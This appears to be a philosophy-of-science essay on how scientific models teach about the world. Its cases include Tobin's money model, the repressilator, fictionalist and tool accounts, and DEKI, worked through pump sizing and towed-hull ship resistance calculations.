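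Both sides needed other evidence to argue about the actual economy. Tobin imagined a statistician who finds that shoe sales track national income closely. Nobody would expect to control the economy by fixing the growth of shoe production at 4 percent, because shoemakers respond to demand. The monetarists themselves complained that the Federal Reserve had behaved like the shoemakers, letting the money supply rise and fall with business activity. If so, Tobin argued, the historical correlation between money and income is largely a result of the Federal Reserve responding to the economy.

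Cagan replied that money and the economy can influence each other, and that historians can partly separate the two directions by comparing episodes. During the banking panic of 1914, a 1908 law let banks issue emergency notes. The money stock did not fall much, and no severe slump followed. In 1929–33, both the money stock and the economy collapsed. This contrast seems better evidence for money's influence than any number of leads, and Tobin's model doesn't weaken it. Cagan also defended leads as a useful clue, since most economic effects come after their causes.

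Money can also affect output without helping to predict it. Economists say that money "Granger-causes" output if past values of money improve predictions of output beyond what the other past data allow. *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* extends Tobin's argument with examples in which money fails this test even though the central bank's rule for setting it affects how much output fluctuates.

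### A ring of three genes

Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built the second model, the repressilator, at Princeton and described it in 2000. Biologists had suspected since the 1960s that cells keep time with feedback loops in which the product of one gene controls another. The mathematics used to describe these loops came largely from physics and engineering, and no one had shown directly that a loop built from scratch would work in a cell.

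Cells copy a gene into messenger RNA and use the copy to make a protein. Some proteins, called repressors, bind to DNA and stop the cell from copying a particular gene. Elowitz and Leibler took three repressors from different sources and arranged them in a ring in which LacI blocks the gene for TetR, TetR blocks the gene for CI, and CI blocks the gene for LacI.

Before building anything they wrote down two equations for each gene. If $m_i$ is the amount of messenger RNA from gene $i$, $p_i$ the amount of its protein, and $p_j$ the amount of the protein that represses it, then

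$$\frac{dm_i}{dt} = -m_i + \frac{\alpha}{1+p_j^{\,n}} + \alpha_0, \qquad \frac{dp_i}{dt} = -\beta\,(p_i - m_i).$$

The term $-m_i$ is the decay of messenger RNA, whose average lifetime serves as the unit of time. The fraction is new production, which equals $\alpha$ when there is no repressor. The unit of protein is defined so that production is half of $\alpha$ when $p_j = 1$. The exponent $n$ sets how sharply production falls as repressor increases. With $n = 2$, three units of repressor cut production to a tenth of $\alpha$. The constant $\alpha_0$ is leakage, the small amount of messenger RNA a cell makes however much repressor is present. In the second equation, the protein level follows the level of its messenger RNA with a delay, and $\beta$ is the decay rate of protein divided by that of messenger RNA.

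When LacI is plentiful, the cell stops making TetR, and as the existing TetR decays, CI builds up. CI then shuts off LacI, which lets TetR return, and so on around the ring. A change that travels once around the ring comes back reversed because it has passed through an odd number of repressors. In a ring of two, it would come back unreversed, and whichever gene was on would stay on.

An odd number is not enough, because the three proteins can also settle at equal levels. To see when they do, let $S$ be the drop in a gene's production, at those equal levels, for a small unit rise in its repressor. The balance is unstable, and the ring oscillates, when $S \geq 2$ or when

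$$\frac{(1+\beta)^2}{\beta} < \frac{3S^2}{4-2S}.$$

The left side is smallest when protein and messenger decay equally fast ($\beta = 1$), and $S$ then has to exceed 4/3. Without leakage, $S = n\,p^n/(1+p^n)$, which is less than $n$. The condition therefore cannot hold if $n = 1$, so the repressor molecules have to reinforce one another's effect.

Elowitz and Leibler used these results to guide construction. They chose control regions for the genes that were strong when free and tightly shut off when repressed, which raises $S$. Many bacterial proteins last far longer than a typical messenger RNA, which lasts about two minutes, so they added a tag to each repressor that marks it for destruction by the cell. In the case they simulated, $n$ was 2 and protein lasted five times as long as messenger RNA. This gives an $S$ of about 1.9, above the threshold of about 1.5.

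### Bacteria, dice and voltages

Elowitz and Leibler could not determine from the equations whether the circuit would work in a living cell, since most of the biochemical values were uncertain. They put the circuit into the bacterium *E. coli*, along with a gene for a green fluorescent protein that TetR also represses, so that each cell would brighten and dim as its TetR fell and rose. They filmed single cells growing into small colonies and tracked at least 100 lines of descent in each of three colonies.

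At least 40 percent of the cells oscillated according to a statistical test, though the figure depends on the test's cutoff. Peaks came about 160 minutes apart, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The cells divided every 50 to 70 minutes, so each oscillation lasted longer than the cell in which it began, and daughter cells continued the cycle from the point their parent had reached. Cells with a deliberately disrupted circuit, or with only the fluorescent gene, showed no similar oscillations. Knuuttila quotes Elowitz's later recollection that the result was "both reassuring and somewhat surprising".

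The rhythm was also very irregular. Sister cells drifted apart, with half of the eventual difference between them appearing within about 95 minutes, and some cells skipped a beat. The original equations don't produce this irregularity because they treat the amount of protein as varying smoothly. Elowitz and Leibler therefore simulated a version in which individual molecules bind, form and decay at random. The simulated cells still oscillated, but their rhythm stayed regular for only about two periods. Random molecular events were therefore enough to produce this kind of irregularity, but the simulation couldn't establish that they caused it in the bacteria. Elowitz and Leibler wanted longer experiments to rule out alternatives such as chaotic dynamics.

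Researchers could not easily see or adjust what was happening inside the bacteria, so others turned to electronics, where engineers already knew the ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of components that each reverse their input. In the electronic repressilator, three voltages represent the three proteins. The circuit oscillated regularly despite electrical noise and delays, and Knuuttila reports that a group of such circuits could be synchronized. But nobody knew how to translate its resistances and capacitances into biochemical quantities, so the researchers could not say why the bacteria in a colony failed to synchronize. Hellen, Volkov and colleagues (2011), in *An Electronic Analog of Synthetic Genetic Networks*, later reduced this problem with a circuit that follows the production and decay of proteins more closely and has easily adjustable settings.

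Biologists eventually found the source of much of the irregularity by changing the living circuit. According to *Frequency spectra and the color of cellular noise*, most of it arose when TetR was scarce, because the gene it controls switched back on at too low a threshold. Adding DNA that binds stray TetR raised the threshold. *Cut the noise or couple up* reports that with this and other changes, whole populations stayed in step for tens of generations without signals passing between cells. *Light-driven synchronization of optogenetic clocks* notes that the improved oscillations are also slower.

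These versions share a design but differ in medium, and they support Knuuttila's view that the medium affects which questions researchers can use a model to answer. If only the shared design mattered, researchers would have had no reason to build the circuit in bacteria after solving the equations.

### Two meanings of "possible"

Both models concern what is possible, which can mean two quite different things. In *Modeling the Possible*, Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues distinguish epistemic from objective possibility. Something is epistemically possible if current knowledge does not rule it out, and objectively possible if the world really could be that way, whatever anyone knows. The less people know, the less they can rule out, so the more things are epistemically possible. The philosopher John Norton therefore objects that epistemic possibility lets scientists assert possibilities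 when they should keep quiet.

Before 2000, a working ring of repressors in a cell was epistemically possible. The bacteria then provided an actual case, which showed that such a ring was objectively possible. No one had to understand all the chemistry of *E. coli* to show this, because that chemistry was present in the experiment.

Tobin could not build the economy he modeled. Knuuttila holds that his model, too, addresses an objective possibility, but she grants that Tobin never said whether such an economy could exist. She points to a long line of theories, from Knut Wicksell to Nicholas Kaldor, on which the money supply responds to the needs of business. These theories make the idea respectable, but they don't show that an economy could satisfy all of Tobin's assumptions together. Tobin didn't need to show that for his purpose, because an inference is invalid if there is a coherent case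 in which the evidence holds and the conclusion fails. But a reader who wants to know whether Friedman was wrong about the United States needs a case that could plausibly have been the United States, and the model doesn't supply one.

Michael Weisberg calls a model *dynamically faithful* if its output matches the phenomenon, and *representationally faithful* if its inner workings match the phenomenon's causes. Tobin aimed only for dynamical faithfulness. His exercise also shows the risk of relying on it, since his passive-money economy reproduced the timing better than the one built on Friedman's theory, and at most one of them could have the causes right. The repressilator likewise reproduces a self-sustaining rhythm, but that doesn't establish how natural daily clocks work. Those clocks seem to combine activating and repressing controls, and they are far more reliable than the original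 circuit was.

### Knowing several ways a thing could happen

In *Enlightening falsehoods*, Le Bihan argues that these models can offer understanding of money and of biological clocks even if they don't identify actual causes. She calls this modal understanding and defines it as knowing how to navigate some of the "possibility space" of a phenomenon. That space contains the arrangements of factors that could produce all or part of the phenomenon, which she calls dependency structures, and the relations among those arrangements.

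She describes three levels of this skill. At the most basic level, a person knows how one arrangement produces the phenomenon. An economist at this level can explain why Tobin's passive money turns first. At the next level, the person also knows how different arrangements are related, for instance that reversing the direction of influence between money and income shortens the lead. At the highest level, the person knows a constraint on the whole space. Le Bihan's example is Bell's theorem, which shows that no theory can reproduce all quantum phenomena if it both excludes influences at a distance and gives each experiment a single outcome. The rule that a ring made only of repressors needs an odd number of them to oscillate constrains only one region of the space, since other kinds of circuit can oscillate too.

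Knuuttila adopts the idea and attributes the lasting reputation of Tobin's article to modal understanding. This is plausible because critics had made the bare logical point ten years earlier, and Tobin added a worked mechanism that let readers see which assumptions produced the lead and what would happen without them.

Some possibilities may not be worth knowing. In Knuuttila and colleagues' volume, Collin Rice argues that learning about any possible system deepens our understanding of real phenomena. Paul Teller thinks that scientists need to know only the possibilities that past events have left open. Rice's view seems too broad to guide research, because there are endless ways to generate a six-month lead and most would teach an economist very little. But Teller's view would exclude much of what made these two models useful, since Tobin's argument works even if the history of central banking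 means that his economy can no longer exist.

### Merely possible targets

A defender of representation can reply that both models represent merely possible systems. Tobin's model would then represent a possible economy as a map represents a city. Knuuttila answers that this adds nothing to the explanation of how anyone learns from the model. Her answer is convincing for Tobin's model. Nobody can inspect the possible economy to check the model against it, and the model is its only description, so the match is guaranteed and gives no reason to trust the model.

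The reply is stronger if the target is something actual, such as what existing things are capable of. The proteins LacI, TetR and CI were capable of forming a clock before anyone put them in a ring, just as sugar in a dry jar is capable of dissolving. On this view, Elowitz and Leibler's equations represented a real capacity of these molecules fairly well, which seems true. This also fits Knuuttila's view of accurate representation as an achievement, because the equations alone gave no assurance that the capacity existed, and the evidence for it came from the bacteria.

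Knuuttila overstates one point. She concludes that the repressilator models, including the electronic one, lack an actual target because none of them aims to represent a naturally evolved circuit. But once the bacteria existed, they were an actual system. Researchers ran the random simulation to find out why those bacteria were irregular, and they built the electronic version partly to learn why the bacteria fell out of step. They could not match its resistances to rates inside the cell, and this failure of representation stopped them. Her argument is safest for the first set of equations, which Elowitz and Leibler used to design a circuit that did not yet exist.

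## Currie: models judged by what they are for

Elowitz and Leibler used their first equations to design something that did not exist yet, as engineers do all the time. In *From Models-as-fictions to Models-as-tools*, Adrian Currie (2017) bases his case for the tool view on such work. He argues against fictionalists, who compare scientific models to novels and children's games of pretend. Their comparison addresses a real puzzle about what Volterra was studying when he studied fish that never run short of food.

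### Imaginary fish

Ecologists argue about what "the prey" in Volterra's model do, and some of their claims are right and others wrong, even though no fish in the Adriatic behave exactly as his equations require. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Models and Fictions in Science*, takes this way of talking at face value. On his account, a modeler uses words or equations to specify an imaginary system, works out how it behaves, and then compares it with a real one. Such systems, he holds, are "imagined concrete things". They don't exist, but if they did, they would occupy space and time and have causes and effects, as Volterra's fish would if they were real, because they would be fish rather than numbers or sets.

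Comparing a model with the world then becomes fairly ordinary. Readers of *Animal Farm* notice that events on the farm resemble events in Soviet Russia without having to find an abstract structure that the two share. An ecologist can likewise compare swings in the number of imaginary fish with swings in the number of real ones. Goodman objected that everything resembles everything else in some respect. Godfrey-Smith accepts this but points out that it never stopped anyone from seeing a special connection between *Animal Farm* and Russia.

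Most models contain far less detail than a novel, but so do some stories. Godfrey-Smith writes that "parables are like narrative algebra," while richly detailed novels are closer to large computer simulations. He regards the computer as an aid to imagination, because modelers can describe situations whose consequences they can't work out in their heads. He doesn't extend the account to all of science, or even to all models. For example, it doesn't cover the 1:50 replica of part of the New Orleans canal system that the US Army Corps of Engineers built after Hurricane Katrina, because the water in it was real.

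The main difficulty, as Godfrey-Smith himself stresses, is that this description of scientific practice is hard to reconcile with a sober view of what exists. If imaginary fish do not exist, they have no properties, and it is unclear what the ecologist is comparing with real fish.

### Games of make-believe

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen approach the problem with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, which starts from children's games. Suppose some children agree that every tree stump in a wood is a bear. The stumps are "props", and the agreement is a "principle of generation", a rule that settles what the players should imagine, given the props. If a bush hides a stump that nobody has noticed, there is a bear behind the bush in the game, even though nobody has imagined it.

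For a novel, the prop is the text. In *Models, Fiction and the Imagination*, Levy uses Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain* as an example. The text states that Hans Castorp visits his cousin at a sanatorium near Davos. It never states that Castorp dies in the First World War, but Levy counts his death as part of the story because readers can infer it.

For a model, the prop is a description, such as a set of equations, and the principles of generation come from mathematics and background theory. For example, anyone who applies the rules of calculus to Volterra's equations has to accept that, in the model, fishing raises the average number of prey, even though this isn't written in the equations. Modelers can therefore discover things that nobody deliberately put in a model, and they can also get them wrong, because their intentions don't determine what is true in it. Levy thinks this makes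 Walton's theory a better fit for models than theories on which a fiction's content is whatever its author meant. Frigg and Nguyen add that the imagined system can also represent a real target, which they explain with an account they call DEKI.

On Adam Toon and Arnon Levy's "direct" view, modelers imagine things about the real target rather than about a separate imagined system. In Walton's example, someone explains that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener thinks of Italy as a boot to learn where the town is, and doesn't need a second, imaginary country. Similarly, an ecologist would imagine that the actual fish of the Adriatic never run short of food.

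The direct view doesn't have to posit nonexistent fish, but it has trouble explaining models that have no real target. For example, James Clerk Maxwell modeled the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. The ether doesn't exist, so he can't have been imagining things about it. The view also has trouble explaining models of a general kind of thing, such as predators and prey in general, because there is no single system for modelers to imagine things about.

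### Whose imagination?

In *Imagination extended and embedded*, Knuuttila (2017) criticizes both versions. She argues that Toon and Levy give up surrogate reasoning, since scientists have to keep a model separate from its target to ask how well it fits. But she shares their doubts about imagined systems, because imaginings occur in individual minds and science is a joint activity.

Knuuttila identifies three problems of coordination. Scientists would have to compare an imagined object with the world, although nothing actually has the object's properties. They would have to connect it with their equations and diagrams, although these are their only shared access to it. They would also have to make sure they were all imagining the same thing. Frigg answers the last problem by saying that people who follow the same rules of a game imagine the same things. Knuuttila replies that these are rules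 for using public things, such as equations, so the public things are what allow scientists to coordinate.

Weisberg and Reisman's simulation supports her point. The simulation and Volterra's equations suit different questions, even though a fictionalist would presumably treat them as two descriptions of the same imaginary animals. What ecologists can learn therefore depends on the description, which fictionalists treat as secondary.

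Her other example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Black and white checkers sit on a board, and each one moves if too few of its neighbors share its color. Even a slight preference for similar neighbors can leave the board sharply divided. Knuuttila thinks this model is too bare to imagine as an actual neighborhood and works more like a demonstration. Other models have so many dimensions that nobody could picture them.

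These objections are very strong against the view that modelers learn by inspecting a mental picture, but weaker against Walton's theory, on which a game of make-believe can include a bear behind the bush that no one imagines. Levy also distinguishes a rich sense of imagining, in which people see something in the mind's eye, from a thin sense, in which they consider a claim without taking it to be true. Two ecologists could picture different fish, or none, and still agree that the average number of prey is $d/c$. But anyone who gives this defense concedes much of what Knuuttila wanted. If the equations and the rules of calculus determine everything the two ecologists agree on, the imaginary fish do little to explain how they learned it.

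Other critics reject the comparison with fiction more broadly. In *Models as fictions, fictions as models* (2016), Gregory Currie (not the Currie who holds the tool view) doubts that the comparison tells us much about models. Giere objected that models and fictions play different roles in society. He also worried that calling models fictions would help the Intelligent Design movement. That may be a reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence that the comparison is wrong.

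Weinert (2017), in *Hypothetical, not Fictional Worlds*, argues that scientists can correct a model's idealizations, while nobody can do the same for a work of fiction. This is true of the frictionless ice rink but less convincing for the standard theory of boiling, which fails once its idealizations are corrected.

### Two premises from engineering

Adrian Currie has a milder complaint. He accepts that fictionalists capture crucial aspects of modeling but denies that their account covers all of it. He argues from two premises about engineering and design:

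1. Fictionalists, like most philosophers who write about models, hold that a model teaches us about the actual world because it resembles a target. But engineers sometimes use a model to build the target. While they are doing so, it is unclear what the model is supposed to resemble.
2. Fictionalists often hold that a model has its content only because someone interprets it. But in some engineering work a model succeeds as long as it produces the right outputs, and nobody has to interpret it in this way.

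Currie concludes that philosophers need an account broader than fictionalism, with room for fictionalism where it fits. Either of his premises, if true, shows that fictionalism doesn't cover every model, but neither proves that models are tools. He offers the tool view as an account that can handle both the engineering cases and the fictions.

Several of Currie's examples, as Sartori reports them, come from hydraulics. Engineers use some highly simplified models only as a starting point for more detailed models of actual wells and pumps. They also put hypothetical values into basic equations for flow and pressure and calculate what follows within the model.

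The choice of a pump for a new well illustrates both premises. Suppose a village plans a well with water 12 meters below the ground and wants 2 liters per second. The power the pump needs is

$$P = \frac{\rho g Q H}{\eta},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic meter), $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 meters per second squared), $Q$ is the flow in cubic meters per second, $H$ is the height in meters, and $\eta$ is the fraction of the pump's power that goes into lifting water. If $\eta$ is 0.6, the village needs a pump of about 390 watts. The well and the pump don't exist yet, so the model has nothing to resemble. A contractor could also read the 390 watts off a printed chart and order the right pump without imagining a well or knowing the formula.

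### The needle and the mockup

Currie sees a model as a material object that people put to a particular use in a particular context. He distinguishes its *vehicle*, the material or medium that carries the model, from its *content*, which depends on what people use the model for.

He explains this dependence with the idea of F-properties. A tool's F-properties are the properties that matter to some function $F$. When the function of a sewing needle is to take a thread, the size of its eye is an F-property and its color is not. The color matters instead when someone has dropped the needle on a carpet and is trying to find it.

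Engineers sometimes call their design models "mockups". Aircraft designers, for example, might build a full-size plywood cockpit to find out whether pilots can reach the switches. The F-properties are then the distances between the seat and the panels. The wood, the weight and the missing wiring make no difference. If the designers also want to know whether pilots can read the instruments at night, the lamps and the glass also matter. The designers value the mockup for how it helps them create an aircraft, and it does not represent an existing one.

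This suggests a simple explanation of how we can learn from false models. A falsehood does no harm if it concerns only properties irrelevant to the model's function. Plywood is a poor material for an airliner, but the material doesn't affect how far a pilot can reach. It can be hard to know which properties are irrelevant, though, because some falsehoods only look harmless, as Volterra's assumption of unlimited food did.

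Currie holds that when people use a model to explain how a real system behaves, the relevant F-properties are the ones that make the model a good representation. Representation is therefore one function a model can have, so the tool view also covers the cases that fictionalists favor. He thinks the tool view is more unified than fictionalism and easier to accept as a claim about what exists, since a physical object such as a plywood cockpit raises fewer metaphysical questions than an imaginary fish.

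### A target that does not exist yet

A fictionalist might respond to the premise about resemblance that the mockup resembles the planned aircraft. But the designers are still using the mockup to settle the plan, as with Boon and Knuuttila's turbine.

*Models in Engineering and Design* offers a better description, which distinguishes representing from designing by their "direction of fit". If a map doesn't match the city, the mapmaker has to correct the map, whereas if a finished cottage doesn't match the architect's model, the builders have departed from the design. The chapter's examples include a model of a weekend cottage, which is a design for its target, and a bioengineered "lung chip", which represents its target. *Models in Science and Engineering* argues that anyone who thinks models represent their targets indirectly has to recognize both directions of fit.

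The premise about resemblance is true of the thing engineers are designing but not of everything their model has to represent accurately. People who design something new still depend on accurate information about things that already exist. The pump formula needs the right density for water, and the cockpit test needs pilots with arms of realistic length.

The premise also counts against some fictionalists more than others. It is a problem for Godfrey-Smith, who relies on similarity between imaginary and real systems, and for Toon and Levy, who say modelers need a real system to imagine things about. Frigg and Nguyen require neither. Sartori, who defends a version of their account, grants that a design model represents nothing in the world until someone builds the thing it describes. He still counts it as a model because engineers interpret it. Representation usually requires a rule for translating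 a model's features into claims about its target, and he suggests that for a design the rule produces building instructions instead. Currie has to rely on his premise about interpretation to show that this account is too narrow.

### How much interpretation does success require?

Even the contractor with the printed chart can't use it without interpreting the 12 as meters and the 390 as watts. He can ignore only the steps that connect the two numbers.

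Ignoring it can be expensive. The atmosphere can push water up a pipe by at most

$$h = \frac{p}{\rho g} \approx \frac{101{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 9.81} \approx 10.3 \text{ meters},$$

where $p$ is air pressure at sea level in pascals. A 390-watt pump at the bottom of a 12-meter well will push the water up and work as intended. A suction pump at ground level relies on the atmosphere to bring the water up to it, so it will deliver nothing, however powerful it is. Someone who understands that the formula gives the power needed to lift water that has already reached the pump can see the danger. The contractor, who knows only the chart, cannot. Correct outputs are enough for success on a particular occasion, but interpretation helps people recognize where the success will end.

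Some objects can be used without anyone having to interpret them. Foundry workers, for example, press a wooden pattern into sand to make a mold and then pour in metal. The casting comes out in the right shape whatever anyone takes the pattern to mean. Cases like this support Currie's premise best, but they also look least like models, and many people would call the pattern a tool instead.

A weakness of Currie's positive account is that being a tool doesn't distinguish models from hammers, which are also material objects that people put to a particular use. Currie could limit the relevant functions to finding something out, which would exclude the hammer and the foundry pattern but let in telescopes and thermometers. He could also require that people use the tool for surrogate reasoning. This would exclude the telescope, though perhaps not the thermometer, and it would bring back some interpretation,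 because the user has to take the model to bear on something else.

Currie doesn't need a sharp boundary to show that fictionalism is too narrow, unless "models are tools" is supposed to define what a model is. The idea of F-properties is useful either way, because people can use it to identify which features of a model to check for a given job.

### Good enough for what?

Scientists can know which features of a model matter without knowing whether those features are good enough. The philosopher Wendy Parker, who has written extensively about climate models, took up this question in a 2020 paper on "adequacy for purpose". She argued that scientists should assess a model by its fitness for a particular purpose rather than by its overall accuracy. Fitness depends on the model's target, who uses the model, how they use it, and the circumstances.

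A flood model that takes three days to run is useless for issuing a warning tomorrow, however accurate it is. A cruder model that runs in ten minutes may be good enough. The pump formula gives the right power for the 12-meter lift wherever the pump stands, so it is adequate for sizing a pump at the bottom of the well but not for deciding whether a pump at the top will work.

Parker and Currie both make purpose central, but Parker's claim is about how to evaluate models. Someone could accept it and still believe that every model is a representation. Sartori sees no conflict between Parker's view and his own account, in which a model can remain the same model while people use it for different purposes. Currie goes further and claims that a model's function helps determine its content.

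Parker's standard is also demanding. Modelers have to say what they want to find out and how large an error they can tolerate, because "understanding the economy" is too vague a purpose to test a model against. They also need evidence that the model suits that specific use. For a cockpit mockup of an unbuilt aircraft, some of the evidence could come from earlier aircraft, if their mockups revealed the same problems that pilots later had in the air.

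### Currie and Knuuttila

Currie and Knuuttila agree that people make models and use them for different ends, and that representing a real target is only one thing a model may do. Both support this with engineering cases, where people use a model to decide what to build. They also keep some representational terms, such as Currie's "content" and Knuuttila's "representational modes", which a more radical version of the tool view would drop.

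Currie and Knuuttila disagree about what is wrong with fictionalism. Currie thinks it is too narrow, so he can accept it for Volterra's imaginary fish and add an account of mockups. Knuuttila thinks that treating models as imagined objects is mistaken even for Volterra's fish, because it leaves out how ecologists work on models together. She prefers to talk about fictional *uses* of models. An ecologist can use the equations to explore a world that doesn't exist, but the equations are part of the model.

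Knuuttila and Currie also treat notation differently. For Knuuttila it is always part of the model, while in Currie's terms it matters when it affects the model's function. Arranging the numbers from 1 to 9 in a square is an F-property of the number game if a person has to spot a winning move quickly, but it makes no difference to a computer that checks every set of three numbers. Currie's approach seems better here because it explains both why notation often matters and why changing from a chalkboard to a whiteboard usually doesn't.

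Knuuttila's account is stronger than Currie's where scientists want to explain something that already exists. Currie answers that a model used for this purpose needs the properties that make it a good representation. But scientists often can't check directly whether a model has those properties, and Knuuttila describes how they can still gather evidence that it does, through triangulation.

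## Drawing inferences about a target and intervening on it

An engineer tows a six-meter model hull down a tank and measures the force on it. Her client wants to know how powerful an engine a 150-meter ship needs. However well she has built the model, she still has to infer something about the ship from her measurement. Philosophers disagree about how much anyone can say in general about that inference.

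### Representational force and inferential capacity

Suárez deliberately says little about representation. He requires that a model allow competent and informed users to draw specific inferences about the target (its "inferential capacity"), and that its "representational force" point to the target, meaning that it leads such users to consider the target.

People can establish representational force just by agreeing on it. Suárez imagines stipulating that a sheet of paper is the sea and two pens on it are ships. Someone who moves the pens can then infer that the ships' paths may cross and the ships may collide. He could also have stipulated that the pens are the sea and the paper is the ships, but then he could not have learned about collisions by moving them.

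Suárez requires that users be able to draw inferences correctly, but the conclusions don't have to be true. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, illustrate this with Ptolemy's model of the solar system. An astronomer who infers from it that the planets travel around the earth on epicycles has used the model properly but reached a false conclusion. Suárez's account therefore allows for misrepresentation, unlike the isomorphism view.

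In his 2024 book *Inference and Representation*, Suárez divides inferential capacity into two kinds of rules. As Hudson (2024) explains in a review of the book, a user applies "vertical" rules to reason within the model and "horizontal" rules to reason from the model to the target. In the predator-prey model, an ecologist uses vertical rules to calculate that the average number of prey is $d/c$, but she needs horizontal rules to conclude anything about sardines.

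Suárez declines to explain inferential capacity, and Gabriele Contessa wrote that this makes drawing inferences from models "as mysterious and unfathomable as soothsaying or divination". Suárez defends himself by comparing representation to truth. Some philosophers think there is little more to say about truth than that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and Suárez thinks representation has no deeper nature either.

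Some philosophers of language also treat inference as basic. Nguyen and Frigg point out that these philosophers use it to explain what words mean, while Suárez doesn't use it to explain how a model relates to its target. They add that English speakers already know what "dog" means, whereas it is far from obvious what a towed hull can tell anyone about a ship. In *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) raise the opposite objection, that earlier inferential accounts still depend on something representational, such as Suárez's force. They try to do without it.

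Suárez may be right that no single explanation covers pens, equations and ships. But naval engineers have a detailed explanation of how to draw inferences from a towed hull, and it took them a long time to find it.

### From the tank to the ship

Suppose the ship will travel at 10 meters per second, or about 19 knots, with 3,750 square meters of its hull under water. A 1:25 model is 6 meters long. Areas shrink by a factor of 25 squared, or 625, so the model has 6 square meters under water.

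In the 1870s the British engineer William Froude worked out how to use such a model. He divided a ship's resistance into two main parts, the friction of water along the hull and the force it takes to make waves. He also noticed that a ship and its model don't make the same pattern of waves at the same speed. The patterns match when the two have equal Froude numbers, defined as

$$Fn = \frac{V}{\sqrt{gL}},$$

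where $V$ is speed, $L$ is length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The model is 25 times shorter, so it has to travel $\sqrt{25} = 5$ times more slowly, at 2 meters per second.

Froude found that wave resistance at these corresponding speeds is proportional to displacement, the amount of water a floating hull pushes aside. The ship is 25 times as long, wide and deep as the model, so in the same water its wave resistance is $25^3 = 15{,}625$ times as large.

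Friction depends instead on the Reynolds number, $Re = VL/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the water's viscosity divided by its density. For water at room temperature, $\nu$ is about one millionth of a square meter per second, so $Re$ is 12 million for the model and 1.5 billion for the ship. To match the ship's Reynolds number in the same water, the engineer would have to tow the model at 250 meters per second, and the waves would then be completely wrong. Terziev, Tezdogan and Incecik (2022), in *Scale effects and full-scale ship hydrodynamics*, describe a mismatch in one of the two numbers as unavoidable.

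So the engineer has to separate the two parts of the resistance. The gauge gives only the total, but she can calculate the friction. Froude based his friction formula on experiments in which he dragged planks of various lengths through a tank in Torquay, some varnished and others covered in wax or tin foil. The standard procedure in ITTC's *Resistance tests*, from the International Towing Tank Conference, uses a later formula:

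$$C_F = \frac{0.075}{(\log_{10} Re - 2)^2}, \qquad R_F = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho S V^2 C_F.$$

Here $C_F$ is the friction coefficient, $R_F$ is the frictional resistance in newtons, $\rho$ is the density of water and $S$ is the area under water.

Suppose the gauge reads 50 newtons. The formula gives 34.9 newtons of friction for the model, which leaves 15.1 for the waves. The engineer multiplies 15.1 by 15,625, calculates the ship's friction separately, and adds the two results.

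| | Model at 2 m/s | Ship at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.00291 | 0.00146 |
| Friction | 34.9 N | 273,000 N |
| Wave resistance | 15.1 N | 236,000 N |
| Total | 50.0 N | 509,000 N |

If she had multiplied the whole reading by 15,625, she would have predicted 781,000 newtons, more than 50 percent too high, and her client might have bought a much larger engine than the ship needs. Multiplying by 25 would have given 1,250 newtons, less than 1 percent of the right amount.

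The corrected figure is still uncertain because the simple formula treats the hull as a flat plate. Many engineers multiply the friction by a "form factor" to allow for the hull's curves. For the same model and reading, a form factor of 1.15 would reduce the model's wave resistance to 9.9 newtons and the prediction for the ship by 8 percent, to about 468,000 newtons.

Engineers usually assume that the form factor is the same for the model and the ship, but Terziev and colleagues cite abundant evidence that it changes with the Reynolds number. Friction and waves also affect each other. A theory that ignores viscosity implies that a ship has the same wave resistance going forward or backward, which isn't true of real ships. In a 1971 calculation, viscosity contributed up to 10 percent of wave resistance. According to Terziev and colleagues, engineers could get thousands of different predictions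 for one ship by combining the available methods.

### The four parts of DEKI

Frigg and Nguyen's DEKI account (denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation) describes in general terms what the engineer has done. *The Turn of the Valve* develops it for physical models, using the Phillips machine as the main example. On this account, a model is an object together with an interpretation, which might count one liter of water as a million units of currency. The towed hull needs hardly any interpretation, since its bow is interpreted as a bow.

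*Denotation* is the relation between a name and its bearer. The engineer establishes it by using the hull to stand for this particular ship and the front of the hull to stand for the ship's bow.

*Exemplification* picks out the features that matter. An object exemplifies a feature when it both has the feature and refers to it. A paint shop's blue swatch is rectangular and weighs a few grams, but it exemplifies only its color. The hull has a color and a temperature, but in the tank it exemplifies its resistance. The engineer brings this out by towing the hull at 2 meters per second, reading the gauge and subtracting the friction. The same hull in a travel agent's window would not exemplify its resistance, because nobody could find out the resistance there.

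The *key* translates features of the model into features that the target might have. For the ship, the key consists of Froude's rule for corresponding speeds and multiplication by 15,625.

*Imputation* is the claim itself. The engineer asserts that the ship will meet 236,000 newtons of wave resistance at 10 meters per second. If she is wrong, the model still represents the ship, but inaccurately.

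The ship's friction does not fit neatly into this scheme. It accounts for more than half of the final figure, but the engineer calculated it from a formula based on other experiments and never measured it on the model. Nguyen and Frigg's version of the key covers only wave resistance, but they allow almost any operation to serve as a key, so the whole calculation could also count as one. Either way, much of what she knows about the ship comes from outside the model, as Knuuttila would expect.

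Keys need not rely on resemblance. A chemist who dips litmus paper in a liquid uses a color chart to translate red into "acidic", although redness is nothing like acidity. This counts against Chakravartty's view that successful models must be similar to their targets, at least if he means similarity in the features that people read off the model. He could reply that the chart works only because the paper's color varies regularly with acidity, which is a very weak kind of similarity.

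Other keys use limits. Nguyen and Frigg describe a stunt planner who wants a car to jump the gap in a half-open drawbridge. She models the car as a sphere in a vacuum. If the closed bridge has length $l$ and each half is raised by an angle $\alpha$, the sphere needs a speed of at least

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{g\,l\,(1-\cos\alpha)}{\sin 2\alpha}}.$$

For a 60-meter bridge raised to 30 degrees, this is about 9.5 meters per second, or 34 kilometers per hour. Her key is that the car's path approaches the path in a vacuum as air resistance shrinks toward zero. Mathematicians can prove this for a sphere, but they can't prove the same for every other simplification, such as that of the car's shape. The planner therefore has to rely on her judgment and would be wise to drive faster.

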